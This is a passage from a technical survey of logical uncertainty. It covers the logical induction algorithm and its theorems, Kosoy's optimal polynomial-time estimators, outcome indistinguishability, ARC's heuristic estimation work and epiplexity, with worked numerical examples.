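3. If the trader buys φ at that point, the price of φ must already be 1, or the rule would raise it. Nobody can profit from a share that cost 1. Similarly, if the trader sells φ, the price must be 0, and nobody can profit from selling a share for nothing.

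At these prices, therefore, the trader gains nothing in any world. The prices may be irrational numbers, so the part of the algorithm called MarketMaker searches for rational prices at which the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. These amounts add up to less than 1 over all days, so one trader acting alone can never exploit the market.

Prices found this way combine the opinions of different traders. Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of φ when the price is p, and another buys 2 × (0.3 − p). Together they buy 1.4 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is about 0.47. At that price, the first trader in effect buys a third of a share from the second. The price is an average of the traders' opinions, 0.8 and 0.3, weighted by how strongly each trader responds to a difference between its opinion and the price.

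### Budgets and the combined trader

The next step is to combine all the efficient traders into one and have MarketMaker set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. Adding up their trades would not work, because one trader's losses could cancel out another's profits.

A part called Budgeter prevents this. It gives a trader a budget b and scales down any trade that could take the trader's losses above b in a plausible world. For example, if a trader with a budget of 1 has already lost 0.6 in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose another 0.8 there, Budgeter halves the trade. Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader whose losses never reach the budget. A trader that exploits a market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget its trades stay unchanged.

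The final part, TradingFirm, needs a list of every efficient trader. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid strategy by its limit, it makes no trade that day. TradingFirm then adds up the results with shrinking weights:

$$F_n=\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}$$

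Here B_n^{k,b} is the trade that the kth trader, with budget b, makes on day n, and the kth trader starts on day k. The algorithm can compute this infinite sum exactly because only n traders are active on day n and budgets above a certain size don't change the trade. The proof that the resulting market is a logical inductor is then short.

1. The firm can lose at most the weighted total of all the budgets, which is 2.
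2. Suppose the kth trader, with budget b, exploits the market. The firm's holdings are worth at least 2^(−k−b) times that trader's holdings, minus 2, so the firm's gains have no limit either.
3. MarketMaker sets the prices against the firm and keeps its total gains below 1. No trader can therefore exploit the market.

The same inequality limits how much a trader can win. With budget b, the kth trader's gains stay below 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, the limit is 98,304. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰. Under this bound, the market could repeat the 0.30 mistake more than 10³¹ times before the hundredth trader's profits had to stop.

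The deductive process affects this algorithm only through the traders' budgets. When a new theorem rules out a world in which a trader had lost money, its budget allows larger trades, which give it more influence on prices. Traders can also search for proofs themselves, within their time limits.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems apply to every logical inductor, not just this algorithm. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market that lacked the property being proved.

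| Theorem | What it guarantees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a limit, P_∞(φ) | Only in the limit |
| Coherence | The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability | Only in the limit |
| Non-dogmatism | The limiting price is 1 only for theorems and 0 only for refutable sentences | Only in the limit |
| Provability induction | If a fast program lists theorems, the price of the nth approaches 1 | On day n, for large n |
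| Pseudorandom frequencies | If a sequence looks random and a proportion p is true, the price of the nth sentence approaches p | On day n, for large n |
| Calibration | Of the sentences priced near p, a proportion near p are true, if that proportion settles down | As a long-run average |

The first three concern a state the reasoner would reach only after infinite time. The others concern prices on actual days, but none gives a day by which the prices must be good.

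A logical inductor's prices converge because a trader could otherwise keep profiting by buying low and selling high. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could make at least 0.2 on each swing. It would have to hold no more than one share at a time, because buying ever larger amounts would put an unlimited amount at risk. A logical inductor therefore avoids the endless swings that Demski's argument produces in a computable prior. It does not learn by conditioning on theorems, and if somebody kept pushing a price up and down with well-chosen proofs, traders who bet on the next swing would profit until the swings died out.

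The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them. Each day's prices are computable but may be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ has a price of 0.01. The usual formula would then give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1. With this cap, conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ produces a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. A logical inductor that starts with no mathematical axioms can therefore become one for PA by conditioning on PA's axioms.

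Non-dogmatism means that the price of a sentence converges to 0 only if PA refutes it and to 1 only if PA proves it. Suppose the price of φ fell towards 0 although PA does not refute it. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most 1 in total, but its possible winnings would have no limit, because it would keep collecting shares and φ would remain true in some plausible world. The limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a fixed positive number and κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This guaranteed minimum is about a thousand times lower for a sentence whose shortest program is 10 bits longer.

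A stronger version covers theories with infinitely many axioms. For example, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true together. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting prices do at least as well, up to a constant factor, as Ray Solomonoff's universal method, which predicts sequences of observations using computable hypotheses weighted by their simplicity. A logical inductor can therefore handle empirical uncertainty too, given infinite time.

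### Getting ahead of the proofs

If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. This property, called provability induction, rules out a reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of 0 and changes it to 1 only when a proof arrives, even though that strategy would satisfy part of the coherence requirement.

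Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, PA can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by tracing the whole run. That proof may take far longer than n days to find, but for large enough n, the price of the claim about input n is close to 1 on day n. If such prices kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 0.1 and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas before they were proved, after checking enough of the earlier ones.

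Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences. If PA proves that exactly one sentence in each of a sequence of groups is true, and a fast program can list the groups, then the total price of the nth group on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the total approaches 3, even when nobody can tell which three. In the same way, prices come to satisfy, in the limit, any linear inequality between truth values that a fast program can list. This result includes the requirement from *Inductive Coherence* as a special case, and it explains why prices like 0.70 and 0.60 for exclusive outputs cannot keep recurring.

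Calibration is harder to guarantee, because related sentences can be true or false together. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. For someone who cannot predict the digits, 1/2 is a sensible credence in each sentence. But each block, when it ends, contains more than 90% of the sentences so far, so the proportion of true sentences is then either above 90% or below 10%, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. In cases like this, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning close to the price.

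A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true too rarely can fake good calibration by also assigning 80% to some predictions that are certain to come true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient rule can pick out sentences on which the prices are consistently too high or too low, as long as the proportion of true sentences among them converges. If it doesn't converge, the prices are still unbiased on sentences spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to learn whether each one is true before the next arrives.

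### Hard and easy digits of π

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies supports a credence of 1/10 in claims about remote digits of π. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of the sentences are true in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule could select, including rules that use the market's prices. The theorem states that P_n(φ_n) then approaches p. If the price kept falling below p by some fixed margin, a trader could buy at those times and earn at least that margin per share on average.

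According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor should assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if late digits are hard to predict. This seems to contradict an objection from 2026 that the logical induction criterion forces a logical inductor to know the nth digit by day n, even though the digits show no pattern that a sensible reasoner could use.

The objection holds for the nth digit. Known methods find it in time that grows more slowly than n², so an efficient trader can calculate it on day n and trade on the result. This forces the price to approach 0 or 1, whichever is correct. The guarantee of 10% depends on the digits being hard to find in the time available on day n. For their detailed example, Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the function's usual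 form, Ack(1, 1), Ack(2, 2) and Ack(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, and Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in decimal. The sentence stays short because it uses the function's name instead of the number written out, but no known method finds the digit in time.

| Sentence for day n | Time that known methods need | Price on day n, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| The nth digit of π is a 7 | Polynomial in n | Near 0 or 1, whichever is correct |
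| The 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7 | Exponential in n | Near 0.1, if past prices do not help to predict it |
| The Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7 | More than any fixed tower of exponentials | Near 0.1, if the digits are pseudorandom |

The second row needs its condition because a logical inductor may run for exponential time or longer each day, so its prices could contain information about digits that no trader could calculate alone. The Ackermann function grows so fast that this is much less of a worry, although Garrabrant and colleagues still assume rather than prove that these digits are unpredictable.

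The same digit can appear in more than one row. The millionth digit, for example, belongs to day 1,000,000 in the first row and to day 6 in the second. It is reasonable to have a credence of 1/10 early on, before there has been time to do the calculation, and to be certain later. But the theorems concern only what happens for large enough n, so they do not determine the right credence in a particular digit on a particular day. They support answers like Good's figure of 1/10 for the millionth digit but do not guarantee that figure.

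### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets every price on day 23 to 0 or replaces the prices on the first billion days.

Logical induction therefore passes the first of the three tests easily. *Math for AI safety* suggests using this to improve on FairBot, by taking φ to be the statement that the other program will cooperate and letting the agent's confidence change while it is still searching for a proof. On the second test, the criterion determines credences only in the long run. The algorithm produces a definite number for every day, but that number depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders. Any order gives a logical inductor, and traders near the start of the list have far more influence in the early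 days.

The third test has a similar result. The algorithm determines how its prices change after each new theorem, but does not show why a theorem should raise a credence by a given amount. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the mechanism is "not very transparent". They open by asking how much Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes should have raised their credence in the twin prime conjecture, and that question still has no numerical answer.

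*Logical Induction* lists 17 desirable properties, and a logical inductor has 12 of them, at least in an asymptotic form. The logical induction criterion was designed to secure only two, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and the other ten followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important. The paper also states clearly which properties a logical inductor lacks.

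Logical inductors are not Gaifman inductive. For example, the limiting price of "PA is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. They do come close in a finite sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1.

The logical induction algorithm also cannot focus on what matters for a decision. It has no way to direct its effort towards one sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and prices whatever the traders happen to trade. Metareasoning is the study of how to choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might decide how to spend its computing time while consulting a partly trained logical inductor, though they describe the idea as speculative.

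It is unclear how far logical inductors have two more properties. The first is reasoning sensibly about what would follow if a true statement were false. Mathematicians could do this for Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, and a logical inductor probably could too while the proof was still far off. But no theorem guarantees this, and the limiting price of a false statement is 0. The second property is giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence, as physicists did with Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but it does so by going through every possible trader, which does not explain how anyone invents a good theory.

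### Speed

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff's uncomputable method rather than to a practical tool such as belief propagation. They give no figure for its running time, because that depends on the order in which MarketMaker tries lists of rational numbers when it searches for prices.

A faster search would help, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Suppose each price on day n took n³ steps to calculate. Some yes-or-no questions about n provably take more than n³ steps to answer but no more than n⁵. A polynomial-time trader could answer such a question on day n, so the market's price for "the answer is yes" would have to approach 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. Checking whether the price was above 1/2 would then answer the question in about n³ steps for all large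 n, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other polynomial.

The rate of convergence is also a problem, because no program can compute, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ will stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first would look for a proof of φ. The second would try smaller and smaller values of ε, looking for a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

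This result applies to all logical inductors. It rules out a deadline that covers every sentence, but limited classes of sentences could still have useful deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against its speed of convergence.

### Asking for less

The 2026 objection's broader point is that the criterion is too strict. A logical inductor must eventually prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it, including absurd ones, and a trader exploits the market if its profits grow without limit, however slowly. An approximation that saves time by ignoring unpromising traders loses the guarantee. The nth digit of π is a weak example of this, since a reasoner with that much time could just calculate the digit. The argument about running time is stronger because it shows that a reasoner with any fixed polynomial amount of time must fail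 a standard that supposedly describes reasoners with limited resources.

One suggestion is to require protection only against simple traders, such as those with short programs, and to list the simplest first. This would shorten the list and replace an arbitrary order with a principled one. But it would still require knowing the nth digit of π by day n, because a program that calculates π is short.

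Garrabrant and colleagues had already described the criterion as adaptable. Allowing only linear-time traders would give a weaker market that might run faster. Some sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image instead of mathematics, so that one market handled both empirical and logical uncertainty. For practical use, they imagined a market with a narrow subject and a modest collection of fast traders, using a standard method such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They did not run an experiment to test whether this would learn useful logical patterns.

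Other work uses markets to make decisions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) groups logical induction with the boundedly rational inductive agent from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which lets the highest-bidding trader make each decision. The paper treats the main result about each system as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can reliably beat the market. It also describes older research in which markets learn to act by trial and error. One such system, the Hayek machine, works for any Markov decision process, and later researchers extended it to POMDPs by giving it an external memory.

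## Probabilities defined by what efficient algorithms can detect

A logical inductor assigns a credence of 1/10 to the claim that a remote digit of π has a particular value only if efficient traders cannot predict that digit. Cryptographers have had a precise theory of such unpredictability since the 1980s, because a secure cipher depends on facts that public information fully determines but nobody can work out in time. The same theory can define credences about logical facts without a market of traders.

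### A bit that is fixed but unpredictable

A one-way function f is quick to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random k-bit x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). "Negligible" means smaller than 1/k^c for every power c, once k is large enough. Multiplying two large primes has long been a standard candidate.

Suppose f is also injective, so that different inputs have different outputs. Then f(x) determines every bit of x, though some of those bits may be easy to find. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to define a bit that is hard to find. A random string y of the same length as x is published with f(x). Let b be 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x = 1011 and y = 0110, then y has 1s in the second and third positions, where x has 0 and 1, so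 b = 1. Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could efficiently guess b from f(x) and y noticeably more than half the time could also efficiently invert f. If f is one-way, no efficient algorithm can guess b that well, and cryptographers call b a hard-core bit.

A coherent reasoner who has seen f(x) and y must give "b = 1" a probability of 0 or 1. The sense in which the probability is 1/2 comes from computational indistinguishability. Two families of distributions X_k and Y_k are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time program D that examines a sample and outputs 0 or 1,

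$$\big|\Pr[D(X_k)=1]-\Pr[D(Y_k)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(k)$$

where negl(k) is negligible. The triple (f(x), y, b) is indistinguishable in this sense from (f(x), y, c), where c is a fair coin toss. If a program could guess b with probability 1/2 + δ, a distinguisher could check whether the third entry matched the guess, and would gain an advantage of δ. The converse also holds, so an unpredictable bit is one that efficient programs cannot tell from a coin.

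If tickets on b cost 0.50, no efficient betting strategy gains more than a negligible amount per ticket on average. At any other fixed price, always buying or always selling makes a profit. These averages are over random choices of x and y. For a single pair, a program with the answer built in wins every time, so the probability of 1/2 again depends on a class of instances.

### Aaronson on knowing how

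Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that logical omniscience looks so intractable partly because philosophers define knowledge one fact at a time. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3², but would probably be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether these people "know" the factors.

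Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having an algorithm that answers an infinite family of questions in reasonable time. A person can, without contradiction, have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring.

Someone who can compute f and g quickly can also compute f(g(x)) quickly, but repeating such steps does not produce every function or make them omniscient. Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that starting from simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allowing composition and a restricted form of recursion, produces exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. These do not include perfect play in chess on an n × n board, which provably takes exponential time. By contrast, closing the axioms of arithmetic under deduction produces every theorem.

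Aaronson explains the difference partly by counting. The closure of a countable list of axioms is countable, but the functions on whole numbers are uncountable, so almost all of them lie outside the closure. This argument is correct but does little to explain Stalnaker's example, because it does not show that factoring is one of the functions left out, which would require a proof that factoring is hard.

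Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. It does not explain how somebody learns a new algorithm. It also does not determine which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a question about large numbers in general but trivial as one about numbers that end in 0. Finally, perfect chess on an ordinary 8 × 8 board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so the theory does not explain why nobody can play it. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

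Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* includes algorithmic knowledge and impossible worlds among four standard approaches to logical omniscience. Like Aaronson's proposal, algorithmic knowledge concerns what an agent knows, and it does not provide a credence for someone who lacks a fast enough algorithm.

### The best estimate in polynomial time

Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators do provide one. Let Dᵏ be a probability distribution over questions of size k, and let χ(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a polynomial-time program that outputs a number for each question. It is optimal if, for every polynomial-time program Q, there is a negligible function ε such that

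$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-\chi(x))^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-\chi(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k)$$

Squared error suits this purpose because someone who thinks an answer is yes with probability p minimises their expected error by reporting p. Kosoy proves that, for a hard-core bit, the program that always outputs 1/2 is optimal.

1. The program's squared error is always 1/4. Suppose that Q's average squared error is lower, at 1/4 − δ.
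2. Turn Q into a guesser that answers "yes" with probability Q(x). Its average chance of being wrong is at most the square root of Q's average squared error, √(1/4 − δ).
3. That is at most 1/2 − δ, so the guesser is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Unless δ is negligible, this contradicts the definition of a hard-core bit.

Under suitable conditions on the programs' resources, optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. The estimates for two mutually exclusive answers add up to an optimal estimate for "one or the other". Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for A gives an optimal estimate for B among the cases where A holds, provided A is not too rare. The estimates are also calibrated, in that if a fraction α of questions receive estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, the proportion of yes answers among them is within √(ε/α) of that range. With ε = 0.0001, this margin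 is 0.02 if a quarter of the questions receive such estimates, and 0.1 if only 1% do. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so the definition determines the credences where such an estimator exists.

Proving that optimal estimators exist is harder. Kosoy constructs an estimator, optimal in a somewhat weaker sense, for problems where a fast program can generate questions together with their answers. Hard-core bits qualify because anyone can choose x and y first and then compute f(x) and b. The construction tests every program up to l bits long on l⁴ solved examples and uses the one with the lowest squared error. For l = 20, it tests about two million programs on 160,000 examples.

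Under Kosoy's definition, 1/10 is not an optimal estimate for the question "Is the 10ᵏth digit of π a 7?" when k is the question's size and there is only one question of each size. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both the program that always outputs 1 and the program that always outputs 0. For each k, one of those programs is exactly right, so the estimator must be almost exactly right too. If no fast algorithm can find these digits, no optimal estimator exists. To get 1/10, one has to choose the position at random, for instance from the first 10ᵏ digits, and assume that no fast algorithm does better. A logical inductor can give 1/10 for the original sequence because its theorems concern averages over many days, whereas Kosoy's definition compares errors separately for each k.

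### Predictions that no efficient test can refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from forecasts about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Each case happens only once, so nobody can observe its frequency. The theory allows outcomes to be random or fully determined, so it applies equally well to mathematical questions.

Suppose that Nature gives individual i the outcome 1 with probability p*ᵢ, which may be 0 or 1, while a predictor gives it probability p̃ᵢ. A test A receives a random individual with either the real outcome o*ᵢ or a simulated outcome õᵢ, which is 1 with probability p̃ᵢ. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in a chosen class,

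$$\big|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

If half the outcomes are certain to be 1, the rest are certain to be 0, and no efficient test can separate the two groups, then predicting 1/2 for every outcome passes every efficient test.

Suppose a predictor for random seven-digit numbers gives "prime" a probability of 0 if the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 0.24 otherwise. A test can find the predictor's mistake on multiples of 7 by accepting whenever one is labelled "prime". The test never accepts a real outcome but accepts a simulated one about 0.9% of the time, so the predictor fails if ε is 0.005. Lowering the prediction to 0 for multiples of 7 and raising it to about 0.28 for numbers not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 corrects this mistake.

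Dwork and colleagues build predictors by repeating this kind of repair. They start by predicting 1/2 for everyone, and whenever a test has an advantage above ε, they shift the predictions in the direction the test indicates. For tests without access to the predictions, a shift of the right size lowers the average squared distance between p̃ and p* by at least ε². That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) shifts, or 100 when ε = 0.05, however complicated Nature's rule is.

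The cost rises sharply as tests gain access to the predictor:

| What a test can see | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| Outcomes, with or without the prediction for the sampled individual | Proportional to s/ε² |
| Answers to q further queries to the predictor | s × q^{O(1/ε²)} |
| The predictor's code | Doubly exponential in a polynomial in 1/ε |

Here s is the size of a circuit that carries out a test. A predictor passes the tests that see its sampled predictions exactly when it is calibrated within every group in a matching collection. Tests that can make further queries are more powerful because they can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. To pass a fast test, the predictor may therefore have to solve a problem that the test could not solve alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants credences to respect the logical relations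 between questions, because checking whether they do means comparing answers to related questions.

Outcome indistinguishability does fairly well on the three tests for representing logical uncertainty. It allows intermediate credences and limits what they can be, and thinking longer corresponds to allowing more powerful distinguishing algorithms. But many different predictors may satisfy it, and Dwork and colleagues stress that satisfying it does not make a predictor's probabilities close to Nature's. The method also needs a supply of solved cases from the same population.

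### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often reach a credence about a single claim by reasoning about its parts. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, study one common way of doing this. They propose that if nobody has noticed a connection between X and Y, the default estimate of E[XY] should be E[X] × E[Y]. The shortcut that gave 9/16 for the three-bit formula presumed independence in this way, and the argument that the clauses share a bit corrects the estimate to 1/2.

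The main example is the number of twin primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,200. Accounting for known connections between the two events, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%, to 6,900. Accounting for primes being denser among smaller numbers raises it to about 8,250, close to the true count of 8,169.

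The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one number in each pair must be even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance from the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate, and their probabilities cover only chance. This seriously limits their use as credences, because nobody should bet at a probability of 1 on a conclusion that a better argument might reverse.

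The method can still give a probability where no solved cases are available. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs on the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that at least one output is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Whether such an output exists is a fixed mathematical fact, but there are too many inputs to check them all.

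A heuristic estimator would formalise this reasoning. It is an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and outputs an estimate Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). A proof checker has no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas the estimator always gives its best guess. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
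- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and similarly for multiples.
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, some argument keeps the estimate of X from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Neither does the order of the arguments, or repeating them.
- Estimates multiply when no argument connects the quantities.

They knew of no estimator with all six. For example, taking the midpoint between the best proven bounds gives inconsistent estimates. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, the midpoint estimates of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) are all 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

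Christiano and colleagues also accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Someone might therefore still skew the estimate by choosing which arguments to present, even though the order of the arguments makes no difference. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. This requirement resembles the theorem that no efficient rule can find a consistent bias in a logical inductor's prices.

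### Competing with sampling

ARC has since moved to a target that is easier to measure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the task is to estimate the average output of a program M(c, x) over random inputs x, given a context c and a short explanation of the program's structure. The estimator may take about as long as running M on 1/ε² random inputs. Averaged over contexts, its squared error must be no larger than that of sampling, which is ε² times the variance of M's output. The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists for every kind of program, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

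The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants its average over numbers up to 2³⁰, checks 100 of them, and gets −1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of −1. An estimator that treats the unchecked values as independent with an average of 0 gives −100/2³⁰, or about −0.0000001, unless it receives an argument that explains the pattern. ARC remarks that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis implies something weaker, that the sum of the first N values grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin tosses. That would still justify an estimate near 0 here.

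In 2025 ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for several random problems, including estimating the probability that a random setting of the variables satisfies a random logical formula. By 2026 ARC also had a mechanistic method for neural networks with random weights. On average over those weights, the method estimates a network's mean output with less computation than sampling.

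ARC's larger aim is to estimate how often a trained AI system would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to appear in tests. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling takes around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

Trained networks are much harder to analyze than random ones, because training puts structure into the weights. ARC concedes that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe such structure to an estimator, and it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Cryptography is another obstacle, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch structure form during training instead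 of looking for it in the finished weights.

### Information for a bounded observer

ARC suspects that the right description of structure involves measures of complexity that limit computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure. In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation adds no information to its input, just as a calculation has no value to a logically omniscient agent. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman strategies from little more than the rules and a learning algorithm.

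Let X be random data, and consider programs P that assign it probabilities within a time limit T. The best program minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities:

$$P^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The length |P*| is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer with that much time can learn. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

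A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of an n-bit output is nearly n, or close to a million bits in this example. The epiplexity stays almost constant, because such an observer has nothing to learn from the output.

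*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn something new from a deterministic simulator, but the epiplexity can collapse if the model receives the simulator's source code. The code is of little use, however, to a learner that cannot run it within the time limit.

The best program P* assigns definite probabilities, so the definition does more than measure information. But finding P* requires searching all programs, and in practice Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. The definition is also too coarse for a single yes-or-no question. Building the answer into the program shortens the encoding by at most about one bit, and small details of the programming language can change the program's length by more than that.

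### Opponents and hardness assumptions

Many of these accounts evaluate credences by what efficient opponents can do, as logical induction does with traders. They differ mainly in what the opponents may bet on. A trader can buy and sell any sentence of arithmetic on any day, but the guarantee begins only after some unknown day. A test of outcome indistinguishability gets only a random question from one fixed population, but its advantage is at most ε from the start. Kosoy's guarantee is also an average, taken over questions of a given size, but it doesn't cover small sizes. These guarantees don't help much with Goldbach's conjecture, for which a heuristic estimator would be more useful if someone could build one.

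The results also differ in how much they take for granted:

| Result | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|
| Always answering 1/2 is optimal for a hard-core bit | The function f is one-way |
| Pseudorandom strings have nearly maximal time-bounded entropy | Pseudorandom generators exist, which follows if one-way functions do |
| Modest predictors pass tests that see only sampled predictions | None |
| Some predictors must be large to pass tests that can query them | Counting groups of k mutually linked nodes in a network of n nodes takes time n^{Ω(k)} |
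| A computable logical inductor exists | None |

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version of the fourth result from the milder assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in PSPACE.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The main evidence is that skilled people have tried and failed to invert the candidates. That evidence weakened for some candidates on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement says the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". It names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether multiplying primes is still a good candidate. It adds that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards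 of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

The general assumption therefore survives, because it requires only that some one-way function exists. Injective candidates also survive, including some that Chris Peikert and Brent Waters built in 2008 from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on related problems. The other two assumptions in the table do not depend on the security of any particular cipher.

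The findings matter more for credences about a particular function. Kosoy's definition compares an estimate with every efficient algorithm, including undiscovered ones. If one of the weaknesses gives a polynomial-time method of inverting f, then 1/2 was never the optimal estimate for f's hard-core bits, even before anyone knew the method. In that case, a cryptographer who bet at even odds in 2025 would have been wrong by Kosoy's definition, though reasonable by any ordinary standard.

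## Agents that must predict their own reasoning

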